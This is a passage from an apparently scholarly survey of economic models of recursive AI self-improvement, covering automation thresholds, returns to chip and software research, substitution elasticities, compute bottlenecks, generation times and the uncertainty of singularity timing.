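Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, which they calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Putting these shares into the condition gives

1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.48) = 1.32

The 5% can matter so much because, when AI does all the software research and β_S is 1, software's help to its own research exactly cancels the rising difficulty. The growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to computing power. If computing power grows by 40% a year, a software growth rate that starts at 100% a year rises to about 740% after five years. That is already a Type I explosion, even if AI does nothing to improve the chips.

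Suppose that AI also does 5% of chip research and that the number of chips is fixed. Chip efficiency initially improves by 40% a year, and the supply of human researchers grows just fast enough to hold that rate steady at first. Software growth then passes 1,000% a year in the fifth year. By then the AI workforce is multiplying so quickly that even a 5% share of chip research greatly speeds up chip progress, and the singularity comes a little before the end of year seven. Davidson and colleagues' simulation also includes feedback through output and capital.

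These dates assume that growth doesn't hit a physical limit first. In the version without AI in chip research, software would already be about nine million times as efficient after five years. The six-year figure is therefore better read as a sign of strong feedback than as a predicted date.

### How much rests on the chip estimate

Chips supply two-thirds of the total of 7.48. Paul Luk, an economist at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, raised this point when he discussed an earlier version of the work at a conference. He calculated in Luk (2025), *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"*, that a chip return of 2 instead of 5 would raise the 13% threshold to about 22%. The table extends his calculation to lower returns and keeps the other terms unchanged.

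| Return to chip research (1/β_H) | Share needed if AI works everywhere | Share needed in software and chip research alone | Share needed in chip research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.32 | 36% | 76% | no share is enough |

In the last row, chips have the same return as the economy as a whole. Chip research alone can then no longer cause an explosion, but one is still possible if AI is used throughout the economy.

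The figure of 5 is probably too high for AI researchers who get no extra equipment. The estimate also leaves out discoveries in other fields that may have helped chip makers. Luk asked how stable such returns would be in future.

The chip estimate matters less to the simulation than to the thresholds, because software alone contributes 1 to the left side. With a chip return of 0.32, the left side would still be 1.09, although the singularity would take longer to arrive. The simulation is more sensitive to the software estimate. At the Stockfish return of about 0.83, the left side is 1.15 with a chip return of 5, but almost exactly 1 with a chip return of 2. If the software return were 0.5, the left side would be 0.82 even with a chip return of 5, and growth would fade.

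Chan and colleagues' figure of 26% for the AI share of research and development work at Anthropic does not show that the 13% and 17% thresholds have been met, because those thresholds also require AI to do the same share of chip research across the industry. Even if 26% were the right value of f_S, AI would also have to do about 15% of chip research, or make up the difference elsewhere.

### Duplicated research

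The calculations above set λ to 1, which assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work. For other values of λ, each 1/β in the condition becomes λ/β. The data mostly determine only the ratio of λ to β, so if the true λ is 0.5, β is also half as large and every threshold stays the same.

In the calculation with software and chips, halving both exponents doubles the time to the singularity, from just under seven years to between thirteen and fourteen.

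Duplication would also raise the thresholds if it were worse among AI researchers than among the people in the historical data. If λ is 0.5 for AI and the values of β stay the same, the 13% threshold rises to 24%, and the thresholds for chip research alone and for software and chip research together both double. Full automation of software research then contributes only 0.5, and the simulation's mix of automation is no longer enough for an explosion. Copies of one AI system would have this effect if they all tried the same ideas, but could have the opposite effect if they coordinated well.

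### Tasks that can make up for one another

The thresholds also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. This means that more AI labour on 13% of the tasks can always make up for a shortage of people on the other 87%, though less and less efficiently. A threshold this low depends heavily on that assumption.

The historical record counts against it. Aghion and colleagues note that if the elasticity is 1, growth and capital's share of income should both rise as machines take over more tasks. Machines have been doing so since the Industrial Revolution, yet both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Machines have also taken over research tasks, such as sequencing genomes, searching libraries and analysing data. One explanation is that people invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones, so the automated share never rose. Another, which Aghion and colleagues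 develop, is that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If the elasticity is below 1 and the share of automated tasks is fixed, the tasks people still do limit growth and prevent an explosion.

Luk made the related point that people may want some services, such as company and care, from other people. If so, a growing share of spending will go to those services as everything else gets cheaper. He also asked how the model fits with much less dramatic forecasts. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by only 0.7% over ten years, and William Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that a singularity was about a century away. Acemoglu's estimate covers AI's use in production but not its effect on research, so it doesn't test the feedback loops. Comparing it with Davidson and colleagues' result does show how much of that result comes from research.

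The share of tasks that AI can do need not stay fixed, however. Trammell criticised Aghion and colleagues for treating the automation of research as if it came from outside the model, when research itself presumably drives it. If progress lets AI take over more tasks, this adds another feedback loop, which he reports can make growth explode for some parameter values. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

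## Research inputs that cannot be multiplied

Research takes time and equipment as well as researchers. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and an AI company tests an idea by training a model, which ties up chips. If AI systems can do only part of the work, only that part of research effort can be accumulated by copying them. Whether growth can still explode then depends on how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

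### Two necessary tasks

Suppose a project needs six months of data analysis and then six months of laboratory work. AI makes the analysis a thousand times as fast, so it takes about four hours. The laboratory work still takes six months, so the team finishes almost two projects a year instead of one. Speeding up the analysis further could save at most four hours per project.

A similar constraint may limit the use of AI in science. Radar Digital's article *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed more than 207,000 scientific sessions with its Claude models and estimated that AI could increase scientific output up to 16-fold. With current technology, the estimated gain is about twofold in computational fields, and laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry.

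The project is a case with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Call the elasticity ε, and let X₁ and X₂ be the amounts done of two equally important tasks. Economists usually write total research effort R as

R = [½·X₁^((ε−1)/ε) + ½·X₂^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

The table shows what happens when X₁ rises from 1 to 1,000 and X₂ stays at 1.

| Elasticity (ε) | Research effort (start = 1) | Limit as X₁ becomes infinite |
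|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | infinite |
| 2.58 | 330 | infinite |

If the elasticity is below 1, the unchanged task sets a ceiling on research effort, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling.

### Automation once, and automation every year

Aghion and colleagues apply this to research with many tasks. Machines do a share a of the tasks, people do the rest, and ε is below 1. As the economy accumulates machines, people become the scarce input. However many machines there are, research effort can't exceed

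L·(1 − a)^(−1/(1−ε))

where L is the number of human researchers. The ceiling is higher than L for two reasons. The automated tasks no longer hold anything up, and the people who used to do them can move to the tasks that remain. In the example, research effort doubled when the analysis became almost instant. If the analysts also retrain as laboratory workers, the laboratory can do twice as much, and research effort quadruples.

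| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling on research effort, ε = 0.3 | Ceiling on research effort, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times L | 4 times L |
| 90% | 27 times L | 100 times L |
| 99% | 720 times L | 10,000 times L |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. But as long as a stays fixed, so does the multiple of L. A single round of automation therefore raises the level of knowledge but leaves its long-run growth rate at Jones's λn/(1 − φ), where n is now the growth rate of the human researchers alone. Suppose AI permanently takes over half the tasks, ε is 0.5 and research effort quadruples. With λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3, roughly Jones's values for the whole economy, knowledge ends up 59% higher than it would otherwise have been. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, as in the earlier examples of AI software, it ends up about seven times as high.

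Automation can also continue. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. The ceiling then rises even if their number doesn't. With λ = 1, Aghion and colleagues find that knowledge eventually grows at

g* = (n + h)/(1 − φ), with h = θ/(1 − ε)

where h is the growth in research effort that comes from this concentration. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year and ε is 0.5, h is 4%. With n = 1% and 1 − φ = 3, knowledge grows by 1.67% a year, compared with 0.33% without automation.

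Continuous automation can replace population growth as the source of steady growth. But growth stays steady only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by the same percentage every year, which is again a linear equation. Growth falls back towards Jones's rate if automation slows, and it accelerates if automation speeds up.

### How fast automation has to advance

As Trammell pointed out, the pace of automation should depend on progress itself. Karthik Tadepalli works out the consequences for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Suppose that each 1% rise in software efficiency A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by κ%. The ceiling on research effort then grows in proportion to A^(κ/(1−ε)). Putting that into the idea production function gives a combined exponent of φ + λκ/(1 − ε), which is above 1 if

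λκ/(1 − ε) > β

An explosion on a fixed stock of chips also requires λ > β. If this condition fails, AI labour grows too slowly and is spread more thinly with each new task it takes on. If the condition on κ fails, people limit the pace of research however many AI systems there are. The slower of these two kinds of progress determines the outcome.

With λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, κ has to exceed 0.36, which means that each doubling of efficiency must let AI take over at least 22% of the tasks that people still do. Even if ε is zero, so that no task can substitute for another, the requirement rises only to 39%. Neither condition is a knife-edge. AI doesn't have to reach full automation, but it does have to keep approaching it quickly enough.

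To estimate κ, Tadepalli ranks research tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length. METR's measure of that length doubled about every 131 days from 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute. Given the distribution of lengths in METR's test tasks, each doubling of the length AI can handle would automate about 60% of the remaining work. Together with Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth, these figures imply that each doubling of efficiency removes about 58% of the remaining human tasks. With Tadepalli's other baseline values, an explosion requires each doubling of efficiency to remove only about 22%.

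The condition λ > β is much closer to failing, since the central estimate of λ/β is 1.07. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, and only automation was too slow in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that slow growth in the supply of AI labour is a likelier obstacle than slow automation.

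But the estimate of κ is the weaker part of the calculation. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent how researchers spend their time. The model also assumes that each doubling of task length automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, forever. If AI can never do 5% of the tasks, research effort is limited to about 72 times what the human researchers could achieve without AI with ε = 0.3, and to over 2,000 times with Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61. Such a permanent bottleneck would rule out a singularity but still allow a very large acceleration.

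### Chips for experiments

AI can take over a person's task, but that doesn't supply the chips an experiment needs. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they use to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu instead assume that AI can already replace human researchers completely, and ask whether a fixed supply of compute for experiments would still prevent an explosion.

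The answer depends on the elasticity between research labour and experimental compute:

- Above 1, the condition is the familiar φ + λ > 1, because enough extra labour can make up for the missing experiments.
- At exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts, and the condition is φ + λ × (labour's share) > 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, labour's share has to exceed 71%. Ho and Whitfill put it at about a third.
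- Below 1, growth explodes only if φ itself is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by using much more compute per employee. In 27 yearly observations, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58% more compute per employee, so the estimated elasticity is 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for errors in the data.

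This calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But researchers may learn little about a large model from testing a much smaller one, so they may need experiments close to the size of the latest models. Those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even as compute has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured experiments this way, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

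The two estimates are so far apart that the elasticity remains very uncertain. In the two-task formula, increasing labour a thousandfold would multiply research effort by 330 at the higher estimate, but would have no effect if the elasticity were zero.

The low estimate depends on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on it, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Both estimates also use total headcount, which includes people who don't do research. Cunningham and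 colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

A low elasticity would also limit growth less if the supply of chips were rising. Experimental compute would then have the same role as human researchers in Jones's model, and efficiency could grow in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. With λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and research compute growing by 40% a year, efficiency could grow by 56% a year. A bottleneck in chips therefore limits growth much less than a bottleneck in people, as long as companies can keep buying chips.

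Researchers can also make better use of the experiments they have. Whitfill and Wu mention designing experiments more carefully and using small tests to choose among ideas before running a large one. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. A constant thousandfold gain doesn't change the condition for an explosion. But if AI keeps getting better at learning from small tests as it advances, useful experiments become an input that can accumulate too.

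A different bottleneck would appear if AI improved only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. As AI reduces the compute that one needs, the other takes up a growing share of the total, and progress stalls until AI can improve that one as well. Some gains also have a low limit, since a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, probably starting in work where it is easy to check whether a change helped.

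### Weak links in the American economy

The same arithmetic applies to the economy as a whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), a preliminary draft, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". They set ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Studies mostly put the elasticity between capital and labour between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower. They also point out that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If more computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

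To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how many of them were done by machines in each decade. For private business as a whole, the share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they do grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then, because better machines would have been of little use while people still did all the other tasks.

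These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation advanced half as fast as those answers indicate, the 3.6-point estimate falls to 0.1. The headline result also changed between drafts. The February abstract, which Marginal Revolution's post *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces, put the advantage of machines at 5 points or more, while the March draft puts it at 3 or more across all the industries studied.

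Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in a third of the economy's work, roughly the share that people could do at a computer, would raise output by less than a fifth. They hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so their estimate excludes whatever the displaced workers could add by moving to those tasks.

Their simulations of the future, which use λ = 1 and φ = −2, let automation continue and feed back into research. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks can only ever be done by people.

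The slow simulation is very close to a knife-edge. Jones and Tonetti combine the model's feedback loops into one number, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion. It is 0.95 with the private business figures. If the population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth would be 19% at 0.95 and 9% at 0.90, and there would be no steady rate at 1. Yet growth approaches its long-run rate so slowly that being slightly above or below 1 matters very little for this century.

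How fast AI takes over the remaining tasks matters far more, and past automation may be a poor guide to that speed. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that automation arrives too late even in the fast simulation, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), written for a general audience in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. He nevertheless thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate. A Chinese translation, 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), includes his estimate that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all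 the weak links. According to a note in the translation, Anthropic approached Jones when the article was already in proof, and from 30 June 2026 he was to be on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the company.

### Slow output and fast AI

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about levels of income first. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich in that time grows by 16.6% a year.

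Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. Their objection is that it requires too many things to go right at once:

- AI has to automate work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting their spending to personal services, messy jobs or goods that need scarce materials.
- There have to be buyers for the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
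- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- The automation of research has to make technology itself grow explosively.

The second requirement is the weak-links argument applied to what people buy. The five requirements are connected, however, so together they are less demanding than five independent ones would be. If AI research exploded, for example, AI would probably spread through the rest of the economy faster. Still, the prediction fits Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where growth stays just below 10% until 2040 even if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Moll and Imas have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, which is a much safer claim than the one about the next 10 to 15 years.

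Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect economic growth to lag far behind. As evidence of the explosion, they cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics about fluid flow.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that help it produce goods and services. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore get better at optimising software at an accelerating pace, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to check. A weak link in construction or nursing would hold down GDP without slowing the loop.

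Slow economic growth also does not necessarily cut off the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single AI company can pay for more compute from its revenue, which can multiply while the economy around it grows by 2% a year. This works less well once AI companies need so many chips that weak links in chip production limit the supply, such as the time it takes to build factories and power stations.

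Weak links may also delay the benefits of AI for longer than the dangers. In the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), Jones observes that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can be very harmful. AI must strengthen nearly every link before the economy can produce much more of everything, but someone with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could do great damage by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

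## Whether the equation holds during a rapid acceleration

Economists give the idea production function constant exponents largely because they make it easy to work with. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones called the standard form elegant but saw "little reason to believe that it is correct". Research productivity need not change smoothly as knowledge accumulates. One discovery can solve a series of puzzles, and progress can also stall, as it has with travel time from New York to San Francisco.

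A mistake in the form of the equation can take decades to matter if knowledge grows by 1 or 2% a year, but in an explosion it could matter within months. The estimate of λ/β for OpenAI, for example, covers three years in which software became about 27 times as efficient, or slightly less than five doublings. The earlier path with a combined exponent of m = 1.2 reaches the same gain in 2.4 years. It then assumes that the same exponents hold for every further doubling, all of which happen in the next 2.6 years.

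### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Ord asks how much of the predicted explosion comes from the assumption of a power law. He starts with a general equation, Ȧ = f(A), in which progress can depend on the current level of A in any way. Raising A by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

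If f(A) stays positive and the integral is finite, there is a singularity. For a power law, f(A) = k·A^m, the integral is finite only when m is above 1, in which case it equals 1/((m − 1)·g₀), the formula used earlier.

If Ȧ = k·A·log A, the integral has no finite value, so A never becomes infinite. The growth rate, k·log A, itself grows exponentially. The table compares this logarithmic law with the power law for m = 1.2. Both paths start with growth of 100% a year, and setting k = 0.2 and log A₀ = 5 in the logarithmic law makes the two growth rates rise equally fast at first.

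| Year | Gain in A, power law with m = 1.2 | Gain in A, k·A·log A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 times | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 13 times | 12 times |
| 3 | 98 times | 61 times |
| 4 | 3,125 times | 458 times |
| 5 | infinite | 5,400 times |

After a year, nobody could tell the two paths apart with the rough measurements available for AI. The paths also differ less than the word "infinite" suggests, since A reaches a million times its starting value after 4.7 years on one and 6.6 years on the other.

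Multiplying A·log A by log(log A) makes growth faster still, again without a singularity, and Ord shows that this can continue with further logarithms. But A·(log A)² produces a singularity. The division into growth that fades, stays exponential or becomes infinite therefore covers every case only if f is a power law. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a well-known advocate of the idea of a technological singularity, preferred A·log A because it avoids a mathematical one, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

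The integral depends on f at every level of A, including levels far beyond any observed so far. Strong returns over the next few doublings therefore can't guarantee a singularity, as Thorstad argued, but weak returns can't rule one out either. Ord still treats an exponent above 1 over some range as limited evidence for a singularity.

How people measure A also affects whether growth looks faster than exponential. Elo ratings in chess are based on the logarithm of playing strength, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. The linear gains in chess that Thorstad counts as evidence against an explosion are therefore exponential on another natural scale. The test for a singularity depends less on the choice of scale, because the logarithm of A becomes infinite exactly when A does.

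### Improvement in rounds

The equation Ȧ = f(A) assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. But developers have to build, train and test a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round of this loop the "generation time", by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease.

The time an improvement takes varies enormously. Replacing the lithography technology behind today's most advanced chips could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects such quick changes to stop producing improvements if the underlying model stays the same.

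If every round takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, continuous feedback makes A infinite after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, A is 2 at that point, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the next four rounds.

Rounds can also get shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be their lengths, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ the gains they bring. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if both of these conditions hold:

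- the sum of the round times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite;
- the sum of the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, grows without limit.

The first condition allows infinitely many rounds to finish by a fixed date. Without it, only finitely many rounds finish before any date, so A is still finite. The second condition makes A grow without limit as the rounds continue. Without it, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. When both conditions hold, A passes every finite level by the fixed date.

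Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In another, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit and adds only 1/n to A. This does produce a singularity, because the total time is finite and A still grows without limit.

Suppose time is measured in years and A starts at 1. Both loops finish their fourth round after about 2.1 years. By then A is above 10^600 in the loop without a singularity and about 3.1 in the loop with one. The second loop reaches its singularity after about 100 years. The presence of a singularity, like the distinction between Type I and Type II explosions, is a poor guide to speed.

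The time A takes to double is a poor substitute for the generation time. When each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the rounds stay the same length.

### What happens when rounds stop getting shorter

Ord takes a simple example of shrinking rounds from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, a 1985 essay by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to keep doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

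2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research, which the history of chips contradicts. But a singularity doesn't require the speed to double every round. Moravec found that one still occurs if the computers of generation n are n² times as fast as the first. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together then take about 3.3 years. If the computers are only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

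Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which is exponential growth by a factor of 16 a year. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After five years they are 512 times as fast, and after ten, more than 500 million times.

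Any minimum generation time above zero removes the singularity. If the minimum were one day, computers would become about a thousand times as fast in just under four years and then double in speed every day. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential but never infinite without an unusual function such as A·log A. Ord considers such growth the default once models include the generation time, because it seems very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short.

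A simulation that reaches a singularity, as one by Davidson and colleagues does within six years, can't include a minimum round time. But the date it gives for the singularity may still be a fair guide to when progress becomes very fast. In Solomonoff's example, the three-month minimum changes nothing until the last three months before the singularity.

Rounds could become much shorter before they reach a minimum. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and might keep speeding them up. If a training run that took 90 days needed only a tenth of the computing power, developers could finish it in nine days on the same chips. They could instead use the freed computing power to train a more capable system, in which case the round would still take 90 days but bring a larger gain.

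The size of the gain per round determines what kind of growth follows. In Solomonoff's example, every round doubles the speed, so a minimum round time makes growth exponential. Li and colleagues study a case in which the gains keep getting larger. They use the power-law equation with AI researchers but assume that improvements take a fixed time D to reach the research workforce. A never becomes infinite, however short the delay, but if λ/β is above 1, log A eventually grows by a factor of λ/β in every period of length D.

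With Chan and colleagues' values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 and a delay of three months, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If software is then a thousand times as efficient as it was at the start, it will be about a million times as efficient 6.4 months later and a trillion times after another 6.4 months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds the same limit on how fast the feedback can grow. Extra research effort brings growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter delay or stronger feedback can raise the limit.

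If researchers can keep finding improvements while they wait for a training run to finish, and can put all of them into the next run, more AI researchers will make each round more productive. If they have to see the results of one run before they know what to try next, extra researchers will help much less. Training new models probably involves some of both, and the idea production function doesn't distinguish between them.

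### How uncertain the date would be

Progress may also be uneven. In Li and colleagues' main model, which has no delay, improvements arrive at random but more often as the software gets better, and each multiplies software efficiency by the same factor. With the same λ and β, and an initial rate of progress equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, the smooth equation gives a singularity after 16.7 months. The table shows how this date changes with the size of each improvement. Its last two columns show when an ideal observer could distinguish the acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% risk of error.

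| Effect of each improvement | Average date of singularity | 90% range | Average time until detection | Average time left after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 times as good | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

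When progress comes from many small improvements, the lucky and unlucky waits average out, so the date of the singularity is fairly predictable and the observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left. When most progress comes from a few breakthroughs, the date is very uncertain and the warning comes late. The chance that the singularity arrives within a year is 20% with tenfold improvements, compared with less than 1% with improvements of 10%.

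Watching the process for longer doesn't reduce the forecast's percentage error. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average, because each new stage is a faster copy of the one before. The error in months shrinks only in proportion to the time left.

This affects how early people have to prepare. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a response in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. If each improvement doubles efficiency, it has to start while the expected time to the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the table, progress begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late to have that chance.

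These figures assume that λ and β are known. Li and colleagues allow for uncertainty with a probability distribution whose 90% range for λ/β runs from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the median wait until the singularity in the smooth equation is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

That distribution is only an illustration. Every date in the model depends on constant exponents and immediate feedback, and with a fixed delay the model has no singularity. The detection figures are more useful because they show how hard it would be for even an ideal observer to recognise a very simple kind of acceleration.

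### Limits and exponents that change

A itself may also have limits. There may be a best possible algorithm for a given chip, or a best possible chip made of silicon. AI systems may lack the data to learn certain skills, particularly those that people rarely put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence, because the methods it started with could run out much earlier.

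The power law has no such limit. Adding one needn't change the early part of the curve, but it means that exponents measured there may not hold later.

*Recursive Criticality* includes a model in which further progress gets harder as AI nears the limit of a particular research approach, while the feedback from better AI stays just as strong. If we ignore delays, growth in software efficiency speeds up as long as the feedback outweighs the rising difficulty. Suppose the limit is a millionfold improvement, or about 20 doublings. If the feedback starts out twice as strong as the difficulty, growth is fastest after 10 doublings, when software is about 1,000 times as efficient as it was at the start. If the feedback starts out only 1.4 times as strong, growth peaks after about six doublings, at about 50 times the original efficiency.

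Progress continues after the peak, but more slowly. A new architecture or scientific discovery could move the limit and start another acceleration. Jones's example of a discovery that suddenly makes many others possible would do this, and its effect seems hard to estimate from past growth rates.

People's decisions can change the exponents too. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves a growing share of its AI researchers from improving AI to work such as safety and oversight. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, growth would be exponential instead of reaching a singularity if the company moved 47% of them by the time AI was ten times as capable as at the start, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as capable. Moving a constant share would only delay the singularity. Even with exponential growth, oversight may not keep pace with capability, and Li and colleagues construct an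 example in which it falls further and further behind.

Some measures of AI can become infinite without anything impossible happening. An AI system that makes one mistake per hundred tasks is 99% reliable. If it stops making mistakes, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability only rises to 100%. Ord thinks METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete has the same weakness. It could become infinite for the kinds of computer work that METR tests while AI still lacked other abilities, such as learning continuously or being creative.

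### Very fast growth without infinity

Ord uses an example to show that rising growth rates don't imply a singularity. Capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month. A then grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is the time in months, and stays finite at every date. By the formula, it would grow about 1,300-fold in the first year.

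Ord points out that even a brief acceleration could create many of the same dangers as an explosion. If automated research made progress ten times as fast as it would be with human researchers, each year would bring ten years' worth, but safety research and governments might not speed up by nearly as much.

He describes a plausible sequence in which progress starts exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens each round. Once rounds can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. A power law with an exponent above 1 might fit the accelerating phase well but would incorrectly predict what came next.

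The capability gained during such a sequence would depend on how short the rounds became, how much each one added and how far away the limit was. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.
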